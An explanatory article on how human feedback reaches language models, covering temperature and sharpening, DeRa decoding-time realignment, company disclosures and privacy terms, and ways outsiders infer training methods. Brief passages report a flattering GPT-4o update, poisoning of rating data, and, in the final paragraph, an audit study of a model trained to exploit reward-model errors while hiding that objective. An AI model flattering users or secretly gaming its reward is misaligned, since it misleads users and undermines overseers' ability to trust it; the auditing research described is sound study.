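Karan and Du approximate whole-response sharpening with a search. The system picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the language model assigns to the old and new versions. They report that this nearly matched GRPO on mathematics and beat it on some other tasks, without training or reward.

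Lowering the temperature seems to provide much of the search's benefit. Tomihari and Sato tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems. It scored 50.8 per cent with standard sampling, 68.3 per cent at a temperature of 0.25 and 71.4 per cent with the search. They then fine-tuned the model on responses that the search had produced, and it scored 64.3 per cent with standard sampling and 72.2 per cent at a temperature of 0.25. Fine-tuning had moved the benefits of a sampling method into the weights without anyone judging the responses.

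There are good reasons to doubt that the theory explains all of this. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the search methods don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of compute. Keeping the most probable drafts worked about as well. When the team trained models to match the distribution more closely, one model's score rose from 75.4 per cent at low temperature to 78.4, and another's from 41.7 to 43.6. A third collapsed into very short responses, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response.

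In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) also trained sharpening into the weights, and they provide a way to measure how closely a weight change resembles a temperature change. For a given text, they plot the log-probability of each possible next token after training against its value before. A pure temperature change puts the points on a straight line with a slope of 1/T. Their trained models had slopes between 1.19 and 2.02, compared with 1.14 after ordinary training on a teacher model's outputs. The points for the reinforcement-learning update that favours B wouldn't fall on any such line, because B overtakes A while C remains a sixth as likely as A.

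### Turning β into a dial

The hyperparameter β normally has to be chosen before training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to change its effect afterwards. Their method, DeRa, needs the reference model and one model trained at a known β. The optimum at a different strength, β/λ, multiplies each old probability by exp(λr/β), which is exp(r/β) raised to the power λ. The trained model already contains that factor, since π_β/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Therefore

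π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_β(y) / π_ref(y) )^λ

To generate text, DeRa applies this at each token by mixing the two models' logits:

logits = λ · (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference model's logits)

The table applies it to the model trained at β = 0.5.

| λ | Equivalent β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite (no update) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.396 | 0.538 | 0.066 |
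| 1 | 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.760 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.006 |

B overtakes A when λ passes about 0.35, so here a setting changes which response comes first. But λ controls only how far the system moves in the direction that training fixed. If the trained model had learned to favour C, no positive λ would make B more likely than A.

The formula is exact for whole responses but only approximate when the system applies it token by token, for the same reason as with temperature. The trained model also only approximates the optimum. To see how much these approximations matter, Liu and colleagues trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1, tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and retrained the model at the equivalent values of β. A language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models generally performed alike, and DeRa beat the original model at some values of λ above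 1.

Very high values of λ can garble the text. A chat model asked how to make a fake credit card gave instructions at λ = 0, refused at λ = 1, and refused with words running together at λ = 10. Running two models also doubles the time and memory needed for each response. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a good β and then retraining at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a model to imitate the mixture, which builds the chosen setting into the weights.

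### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Settings and policy updates can imitate each other's effects. The argument for still distinguishing them is that a setting carries little information from human feedback, is easy to undo and cannot give a model a new preference. All of this is true of a sampling temperature that users can change, but much less true of settings in general.

If a developer uses a million ratings to choose one of six temperatures for all prompts, the system receives at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of information from the ratings. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A ranking of four responses has 24 possible outcomes, so it can carry about 4.6 bits, and InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts.

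The arithmetic is sound, but the limit comes from the small number of options, not from keeping the weights fixed. A module that chose among the same six temperatures separately for 1,000 prompts could carry up to 2,585 bits. A system prompt of 200 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry about 3,300 bits. Using feedback to choose between two finished checkpoints carries at most one bit, even if every weight differs.

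Weight updates can use very little information. Talwar and colleagues cite work by Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning on one training example recovered most of the gain usually credited to thousands. A decision that carries little information can also have large consequences, as when OpenAI made the yes-or-no decision to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Reversibility is a weaker reason. Customers can change a default temperature only if the company allows it, and several current models reject such requests. Companies can also undo a weight update by restoring a saved checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Updates made with LoRA, the training method that Talwar and colleagues used, are even easier to remove. LoRA stores the change in separate small matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, so deleting those matrices restores the original model.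 In practice, though, a developer can reset a temperature without affecting anything else, while restoring an old checkpoint also removes every other improvement made since.

The claim about new preferences is the most important, and for temperature it holds up well. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as the exponent α rises, the average reward under whole-response sharpening changes at the rate

dR/dα = Cov( r(y), log π_ref(y) )

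where the covariance is taken over responses from the sharpened distribution. Sharpening therefore helps only when the responses that people like tend to be the ones that the model already finds probable. In the example where people reward only B, the covariance at T = 1 is about −0.09, so sharpening makes matters worse. Flattening helps only until the covariance reaches zero, at the temperature of 3.9 found earlier, which still leaves B behind A.

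Other settings can introduce a preference. An instruction in the system prompt or a judge in best-of-n sampling can make B the most likely answer. And some weight updates teach no new preference, as the sharpening experiments show. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) treats sharpening and learning from task rewards as different objectives that the same KL-regularised training can optimise, so we can't tell which of the two a company did just from knowing that it used reinforcement learning.

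The mechanism definition is still better for naming a route, because a developer's training records can establish whether feedback altered the model's weights. But it doesn't measure how much the feedback changed the answers. For that, it is more useful to ask where the system stores the information that people prefer B. That information could be in the model's weights, in a judge or in a sentence of the system prompt, but a single temperature value can't store it.

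## What developers disclose about their use of feedback

Developers have their own training records, but everyone else depends on what companies publish, by choice or because the law requires it. The main documents are privacy terms, answers to outside surveys, and system cards, which accompany new models and report on their training and testing.

### Four separate questions

A full account of how a company uses feedback would answer four questions:

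1. Does the company collect feedback, and what kind?
2. Does it use that feedback in training?
3. By which route does the feedback enter the system?
4. How much weight does it have against other signals?

A company may store ratings without ever training on them, and one that does train on them could be using any of several methods. A company that truthfully says "we don't train on your ratings" could still use them to choose between two finished models or to set the default thinking time.

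The fourth question is hard to answer even for a company that wants to, because a reward's weight means little without its scale. A reward that ranges from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.5 contributes as much as one that ranges from 0 to 10 with a weight of 0.05. Comparing models trained with and without the signal would be more informative, but OpenAI did not report doing this for the thumbs reward in GPT-4o.

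### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

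The fall is partly due to changes in the indicators in 2025, which made several of them harder to meet, according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But companies also cooperated less. Only 30 per cent of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Some had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

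Five of the 100 indicators come close to the use of feedback:

| Indicator | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Usage data used in training | Naming the five largest sources of training data from the company's own products |
| Notice of usage data | Explaining how users of those products learn that the company trains on their data |
| Model stages | A clear and complete list of the steps that substantially change the model while the company builds it |
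| Model objectives | The aim, the loss function or the measured effect of each stage |
| Feedback mechanisms | Telling users how to send feedback, and publishing a summary of what they sent |

A company could earn all five points without revealing what happens to a thumbs-up or how much weight it gets. The first indicator doesn't separate ratings from prompts, because "usage data" means anything a company collects from the use of its products. For model objectives, the team's sample of a good answer includes the statement that RLHF aligns outputs with human preference judgements. That would be true of PPO and, in the broad usage, of DPO, whether the judgements came from users or paid annotators. The stages indicator covers only changes to the model during its construction, which leaves out sampling settings and probably A/B tests between finished versions.

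### What five companies reported

Stanford CRFM (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and IBM. The Index team prepared Anthropic's report. The table gives the scores on the two indicators about usage data.

| Company and model | Usage data | Notice | Basis for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | No sources and no form of notice disclosed |
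| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 1 | Data from consenting Claude users, without saying which products; notices in the app |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 1 | No sources disclosed; links to privacy pages at sign-up and in the app |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 1 | 1 | Meta AI, Instagram and Facebook named; a privacy page |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 1 | 1 | No customer data used |

OpenAI's zeros don't mean that it denied using such data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces another answer, in which the company quotes the o3 system card as saying that the training data included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That phrase covers a user's essay, a user's click and a paid annotator's ranking, so it answers the second question for people in general but not for ratings.

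Meta earned its points with a more specific answer. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta pre-trained Llama 4 partly on conversations with Meta AI, the company's assistant. If a user replied "no, that's wrong", pre-training taught the model to predict such complaints, not to avoid the answer that provoked them. Meta may also use such conversations later in training. It received its point for notifying users on the basis of a privacy page about public posts and comments, which would tell someone chatting with Meta AI little about how that chat is used.

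IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest total in the history of the Index. It earned five of those points by stating, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, that it doesn't train Granite on prompts from watsonx, the platform it sells to businesses, and that it acquired no new human-generated data. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent as a group, perhaps partly because they have less user data to explain.

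### How far the reports reach the route

Google and IBM earned the points for stages and objectives, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned neither.

Google's answers come closest to identifying how human feedback reaches a model's weights. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company followed supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 with reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback". The post-training data included human preferences, and Google used other models to generate prompts for improving its reward models. So at least some human judgements probably reached the weights through a reward model. Google doesn't say in these answers whether the judgements came from annotators or from people using Gemini, or how much the human feedback counted relative to that of the "critics", which are presumably models that grade responses.

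IBM is unusual in naming its algorithms. It lists a final RLHF stage that uses best-of-n sampling and PPO to align Granite with human preferences. But it also says that it used no customer data, acquired no new human-generated data, and used other models to generate training data for reinforcement learning. Any human preferences must therefore have come from existing datasets, and people may never have judged Granite's own outputs, even though IBM calls the stage RLHF. IBM could have used best-of-n to select either training examples or responses for customers, but the first is more likely because IBM lists it as part of building the model.

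Anthropic lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits as methods used to train Claude 4. Constitutional AI has a model critique and compare responses using written principles, so it can replace some human comparisons. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company also engages workers for "preference selection", which suggests that paid annotators supply at least part of the human feedback. But the list doesn't show how the methods were combined. Although Anthropic has published detailed papers on its earlier training, the Index team withheld the point for training stages, partly because it couldn't tell whether those papers applied to Claude 4.

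OpenAI's answer on stages quotes its o3 launch announcement, which reported an order-of-magnitude increase in compute for reinforcement learning. This indicates roughly how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, but not how much of the reward came from human feedback.

OpenAI is clearer about how it uses feedback to select models. Its report cites the company's account of the failed GPT-4o update as evidence for the feedback indicator. Readers can learn from this that thumbs ratings help OpenAI choose between models, but not whether they helped train o3.

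Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned the point for feedback mechanisms, because although both have thumbs buttons, neither publishes a summary of the feedback. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that it was "unable to provide a summary". OpenAI could compile one from its feedback form, which asks whether a response was inaccurate, harmful or not useful, or failed to follow the system message. Regular counts would help outsiders notice, for instance, that complaints about accuracy had risen after an update. Readers would need to interpret the counts carefully, because the people who fill in forms are not typical users.

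Another indicator covers the system prompt, which developers can change in response to feedback. Anthropic earned this point by publishing the prompt for Claude's chat interface, and OpenAI did not earn it. A published prompt lets outsiders see when the wording changes, but not whether users' reactions led to the change.

Some companies also publish model documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Google was so slow to release its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

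### Privacy terms

Privacy pages address the second question more directly, because companies have to tell users there what they may do with their data. They are less useful for the third, since a company that wants to allow itself several uses will choose a broad verb.

Anthropic asks users whether it may use their chats and coding sessions to "improve" Claude, which could describe any way of using the data. OpenAI's help page uses a narrower phrase, "train our models", but this could still refer to the model that writes the answers, a reward model or the router that OpenAI built for GPT-5. Only training the first of these changes the weights that produce the text.

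Small differences in wording also affect who is covered. OpenAI told Stanford CRFM that it never trains on enterprise customers' data, but the privacy page it cites has only the weaker commitment not to do so "by default". The May 2025 system card for Claude 4 refers to users who "opted in" to training, whereas Anthropic's later answer on notice refers to opt-out notices. Between the two, in August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms and began asking users to choose whether it could train on their chats.

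An opt-out usually covers only new conversations. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. It also deletes a conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless the law requires otherwise. Neither step removes the effect of an earlier training run from the weights. Anthropic has a similar 30-day rule for deleted conversations, but the Index team gave the company no point for its deletion policy because it was unclear how quickly deletions affect the model.

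Opting out of training may not cover conversations that users rate. In 2025, OpenAI's help page warned that if users who had opted out rated a response, the company could still train on the entire conversation. Companies may also keep rated conversations for longer. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic kept feedback for up to five years, compared with 30 days for the ordinary chats of users who refused training. Google kept Gemini conversations that human reviewers had seen, along with related feedback, for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals.

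Companies change their terms, so any comparison of them needs a date. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech*, reviewed a year of changes recorded by Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' policies. She found that large technology companies increased their collection of data for AI training during 2025, including data on people's interactions with AI, and that the policies differed between jurisdictions.

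### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning. Developers must state whether they trained the model on data from users' interactions with it, and whether they used data from their other products. OpenAI would therefore have to answer yes or no where the o3 report has a zero. But the template treats user data as a single category, so a developer can answer yes without mentioning ratings.

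The EU's AI Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation that describes their training methods, their main design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, provides a standard form for this. A developer that trained on thumbs ratings through a reward model would have good reason to mention it there. However, the form requires only a general description. The EU's AI Office and national authorities see it only if they request it, and they must keep confidential information secret. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter version.

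California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover the datasets' sources, whether they include personal information, and how they serve the system's purpose. The law defines training to include fine-tuning, testing and validation, so the requirement could cover ratings that a developer used only to evaluate a model. But the law concerns the data, and a developer can describe a set of ratings without explaining whether it used them to train a reward model or to help choose a checkpoint.

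| Requirement | Use in training | Route | Weight | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Yes, for user data as a whole | No | No | Anyone |
| EU technical documentation | Yes, in general terms | Partly | Not explicitly | Authorities, on request |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes, by type of dataset | No | No | Anyone |

These laws therefore let the public learn whether a company trains on user data, but only officials have a right to information about the method. None of the three laws clearly covers a company that uses feedback to set a temperature or a default thinking time. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly on matters such as usage policies. The scores date from only months after the code appeared, so they are weak evidence about its eventual effect.

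### Reasons for silence, and replies

Companies most often cite trade secrecy as their reason for not disclosing information. Anthropic answered many of the Index's questions about training data by saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google said that figures for its training compute could help competitors work out its approach. Neither was answering a question about ratings, but the argument applies to ratings too. A good method for turning noisy clicks into a reward is valuable, and a rival could easily copy it.

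Companies have little competitive reason to withhold which method they apply to their ratings, because PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling are all public and a competitor gains little from learning which one a company uses. Cursor has published a simplified version of its reward and the length of its training cycle while competing in a crowded market. The case for secrecy is stronger for how a company weights different signals, because those weights may be the product of many expensive experiments.

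The second argument is that disclosure makes manipulation easier. Google told Stanford CRFM that detailed reporting of training data makes it easier to poison, or corrupt the model by planting bad data. Ratings are an obvious target because anyone with an account can submit them. Suppose 1,000 people compare responses A and B, and 730 prefer B. An attacker would need 460 false votes for A to produce a tie. If only ten people had voted and seven preferred B, the attacker would need four.

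The example suggests that a company should keep secret which topics attract few ratings and how it filters suspicious accounts, since both details would help an attacker. It can do this and still disclose how it uses ratings. That disclosure gives an attacker some information, because manipulating ratings is less worthwhile if the company uses them only for evaluation. But privacy pages already warn users that companies may train on feedback, so a determined attacker would probably try anyway.

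A more practical objection is that methods change too fast to document. Cursor has released retrained models every few hours, and OpenAI introduced its reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in one of many updates. A system card written at launch could be wrong within weeks. Anthropic made a related point when it told the Index team that each stage of training has many objectives and that it does not list them all.

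Companies could use their release notes to report when they start or stop training on ratings. OpenAI's release notes already give the dates on which it shortened thinking times, and Anthropic's include a change to the default top-p. Companies wouldn't need to update an entry about ratings with every checkpoint, since Cursor's models change several times a day but its general method doesn't.

Anthropic also questioned the value of some disclosures, telling Stanford CRFM that naming the sources of licensed data wouldn't necessarily make development more responsible. That is a fair challenge, and a list of routes that a company "may" use wouldn't help anyone. Specific information about ratings would be more useful. Users could decide whether rating a response is worth sharing the conversation, and researchers who found a model becoming more flattering would know whether the ratings were a likely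 cause. The public learned about GPT-4o's thumbs reward only after OpenAI had withdrawn the model, too late for the information to help anyone spot the problem.

Some information may be too sensitive to publish but still worth checking. IBM gave an outside audit firm, Schellman, access to Granite's training data as part of a certification. A company could let an auditor examine its reward weights on similar terms and publish only the auditor's conclusion, for example that ratings from users had a measurable effect on the released model. This would partly answer the fourth question for the public without revealing the training recipe, provided the auditor could see the training records and not just the company's description of them.

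## What can be inferred from a model's behaviour

Companies rarely document how feedback enters a system, so outsiders often try to infer it from what a model writes. In 2022, many did this with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and reached the wrong conclusion.

### The case of text-davinci-002

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called RLHF the "core technique" behind them. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the API versions came from "a similar but slightly different training method" that used the same feedback data, and promised to describe the method in a later publication.

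That November a researcher who writes as Janus published a post called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", since renamed *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on a few outputs where many would be reasonable. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, it replied almost every time that there was no one answer, often with probabilities above 99 per cent for individual tokens. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci, the original GPT-3, spread its probability fairly evenly. When Janus rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue from there, the text usually returned to nearly the same ending, once word for word.

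Several sources told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. Janus had blamed RLHF for the model's odd behaviour, which was plausible because reinforcement learning pushes probability towards whatever scores highest. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus apologised for spreading the error and said that over several months they had talked to dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting.

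OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It used PPO and a reward model only for the successor, text-davinci-003. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces these details from OpenAI's model index for researchers, a web page from late 2022. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, so Janus had compared it with the wrong base model. That probably matters little for the random numbers, because Janus found that code-davinci-002 usually distributed them much as davinci did.

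The correction doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the original cause. A comment under the *Update* quotes Jan Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, as saying that the rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models". He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had been through reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning could have copied their habits into text-davinci-002.

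In March 2023 *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003. The strong preference for 97 did not appear, and on another prompt the base model had the most concentrated distribution of the three models. The older davinci also reproduced one of Janus's examples, a story whose narrator kept walking out, in six of its first ten completions, though at temperature 0.3, which would have made any model more repetitive.

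One commenter was unconvinced, because text-davinci-003 kept producing the same sentimental verse whatever the request, while text-davinci-002 was easy to steer. The commenter argued that next-token entropy, the measure used in the re-test, can miss this sameness, because a model may have many possible next words at every step and still end every poem the same way. The post's authors agreed that the phenomenon is hard to measure.

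In February 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of lying about the training method. The user argued that for most of 2022 OpenAI's paper and announcement both tied the name InstructGPT to RLHF, and that nobody seemed to have read them correctly before the model index appeared. A defender replied that OpenAI never explicitly equated text-davinci-002 with the model in the paper, though the company did little to clear up the confusion. The paper's wording partly supports the defence, since Ouyang and colleagues reserved the name for their PPO models only "in this paper". The footnote also makes it hard to prove that OpenAI lied outright. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method that left out reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could have expected readers to misunderstand it.

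### Different routes to the same outputs

Someone who can only send prompts sees samples from the distribution π(y | x). By Bayes' rule, those samples change the odds between two possible routes, R₁ and R₂, as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(outputs | R₁) / P(outputs | R₂)

If both routes give every response to every prompt the same probability, the fraction is always 1. The odds then stay the same however many samples are drawn, so the route can't be identified from outputs.

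In the example with responses A, B and C, the probabilities 0.206, 0.760 and 0.034 can come from reinforcement learning with β = 0.5, from DPO on matching comparisons, or from best-of-4 sampling with a perfect judge. Supervised fine-tuning can also produce them, because its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in its training data. A dataset with 20.6 per cent A, 76.0 per cent B and 3.4 per cent C could therefore give the same probabilities. A developer can also train one model to imitate another, and if the imitation were perfect, an observer could not tell from the first model's behaviour how it had been trained.

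Real training is imperfect, however, and different methods go wrong in different ways. The fraction is then no longer 1, and with enough samples one could tell the methods apart. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three responses, where the reference model never produces the third. If the dataset compares only the first two, DPO can still shift most of the probability to the third, as in the earlier example of likelihood displacement. PPO won't, because its KL penalty is infinite for a response the reference model never produces. Real models give every response at least a tiny probability, so in practice the methods differ in degree.

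Ivison and colleagues found signs of the training method in their models' ordinary text. When given a mathematics problem, their PPO models were far more likely to reason step by step than DPO models trained on the same data, even without a worked example in the prompt.

The objection is correct, but using such a trace requires knowing how often each training method produces it. Suppose 80 per cent of PPO models and 20 per cent of DPO models reasoned step by step. Seeing a model do so would multiply the odds that it was trained with PPO by four. If the developer had also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, nearly all models of both kinds might reason this way, and seeing it would barely change the odds. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore little help in telling PPO from DPO in current reasoning models, because developers train them to reason that way. To estimate how often each method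 produces the trace, an outsider would need comparison models trained from the same starting point on the same data, and usually has access to neither the starting point nor the data.

### Testing for a change of temperature

A change of temperature leaves an exact trace. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, then

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (uᵢ − uⱼ) / T

so moving from one temperature to another multiplies every log-ratio by the same factor. The table compares a drop in temperature from 1 to 0.5 with the reinforcement-learning update at β = 0.5.

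| Log-ratio | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Factor | After the update | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2 | −1.31 | −1.9 |
| B to C | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2 | 3.10 | 2.8 |
| A to C | 1.79 | 3.58 | 2 | 1.79 | 1 |

The update fails the test because its three factors differ. It would fail on the negative factor alone, since no temperature can produce a negative factor.

The test needs at least three tokens, because two tokens give only one factor, with nothing to compare it to. If the factors agree within each prompt but differ between prompts, a module may be setting the temperature for each prompt. A model can pass the test even if its weights have changed, since a developer can store a temperature in the output matrix. Failing the test rules out a pure temperature change but doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from DPO, best-of-n or a new system prompt.

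Top-k and top-p don't invalidate the test, because they leave the ratios between the remaining tokens' probabilities unchanged. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) shows that the same formula recovers the temperature when an API also uses top-k, top-p or both.

An outsider can often detect a cut-off from the system's outputs. With k = 2, the system in the example would never return C, whereas the chance of getting no C in 100 draws without a cut-off is about 0.003 per cent. Retraining could also have made C rare, but finding at most two different tokens on every prompt would suggest a cut-off. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) describes an attack that recovers top-k and top-p from outputs, and concludes that companies probably can't hide such details from people who can query the system.

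The log-ratio test requires token probabilities from both the current model and the earlier one. Many services don't return these probabilities, or return only the highest few. The 2023 re-test of text-davinci-003 had to allow for missing values because OpenAI's API didn't return a probability for every number from 0 to 100. Earlier models also become unavailable. OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 from its API in the same month as the re-test.

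Repeated sampling can replace token probabilities when answers are short. With 1,000 draws from each version, the standard error of the log-ratio of A to B is below 0.1, while the update moves the log-ratio from 0.69 to −1.31. However, the method requires draws saved before the update, and long responses would need a separate set at each position. It also fails for the final answers of a model that reasons first, because each answer's frequency is a total over many chains of reasoning, and a temperature change doesn't scale those totals evenly.

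Janus tried a rougher version of this test on text-davinci-002. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before any useful variety returned. The model's ranking of random numbers also looked unrelated to the base model's. These results are good evidence that the collapse involved more than a lower temperature, and the later correction does not change that. Janus's error was to infer from them that the model had been trained in one particular way.

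### Narrow outputs, overconfidence and stock phrases

Many people still treat a lack of variety as a sign of RLHF. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release a version after each training stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

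| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93 |

The Think model was trained on the reasoning of two teacher models and lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct model went through the same three stages with data from more sources, and lost much more diversity than Think at the DPO stage. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed very little. Someone who attributed narrow outputs to reinforcement learning would therefore have identified the wrong stage. Think and Instruct also finished with similar diversity, so a reader couldn't tell from the finished models alone that they had lost it at different stages.

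These results make it more plausible that supervised fine-tuning caused text-davinci-002's behaviour, because FeedME also trained on selected outputs from earlier models. They are weaker evidence about RLHF in the narrow sense, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relied largely on rewards that a program can check and had no KL penalty. A reward model trained on human preferences might narrow outputs more. The RL-Zero models were also much less reliable than Think, scoring 50 to 61 per cent on GSM8K compared with 93 per cent.

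Whether a model's output appears to become more or less diverse can depend on how researchers measure diversity. On a story-writing task, the variety of Think's wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while the variety of its meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another. This supports the commenter who doubted that next-token entropy could settle the argument about text-davinci-003.

Lower diversity may also reflect fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the drop in diversity remained on one programming test, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. Preventing the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not generally restore diversity, so the loss seems to come from the weights rather than the format of the replies.

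Poor calibration does not reliably identify the training method either. PPO, DPO and training on automatically checked answers have all left models overconfident, and open preference-trained models of similar size differ widely in calibration. The supervised model text-davinci-002 was also poorly calibrated, giving very unequal probabilities to the faces of a supposedly fair die.

Stock phrases and heavy formatting may be better evidence of the reward than of the algorithm. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) used DPO to train copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs that different reward models had ranked. The starting model already favoured bold text and lists, and every trained copy used them more. Bold text increased more when the reward model had been trained on extra examples that favoured it. The training method was the same throughout, so the difference came from the reward.

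Some habits are strange enough to suggest heavy optimisation against a flawed score. Janus describes a summarisation model that OpenAI had deliberately over-optimised against its reward model. It wrote almost every summary to one template and repeated misspellings such as "postponees". Janus also relays a case from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, in which a model rewarded for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party. Human demonstrations are unlikely to teach either habit, but a developer could pass either on to another model by fine-tuning it on the first model's outputs.

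### Access to weights and training data

An auditor who has the weights from before and after an update can compare them. If they are identical, any change in the outputs came from something else, such as a sampling setting, a judge or the system prompt. If the only difference is that every number in the output matrix has doubled, the developer has stored a temperature of 0.5 in the weights. Any other difference shows that training took place, but the auditor still has to find out whether human feedback drove it and by which method.

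Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, looked inside models for signs of the method used to train them. They trained three small open models with six methods on versions of UltraFeedback. One of the methods, ORPO, adds a penalty to supervised fine-tuning that lowers the odds of the rejected response. A language model then gave a score out of 10 to each of 80 replies from every trained model.

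| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Apart from ORPO's failures on two of the models, these scores would not help anyone guess which method was used. Replies with similar scores can differ in style, so the replies may still have been distinguishable.

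The internal differences were clearer. Sinha and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones using the model's internal activations. KTO and GRPO made this easier, PPO and SimPO left it about the same, and DPO and ORPO made it harder on Llama and Qwen. But the effects varied with the starting model, so an auditor couldn't apply a pattern learned on Llama to an unfamiliar system. The methods also used the feedback in different forms, which may explain some of the differences.

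Access to an open model can also expose its training data. Developers format conversations with special markers that first appear in post-training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that prompting with these markers can make a model generate data from that stage. The experiments covered models trained by supervised fine-tuning and by PPO. A recovered answer is useful evidence of what the developer trained on, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to copy that answer or was rewarded for generating it.

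In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, kept this objective secret, and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all uncovered the objective by searching the data, analysing the model's internals and using carefully designed prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

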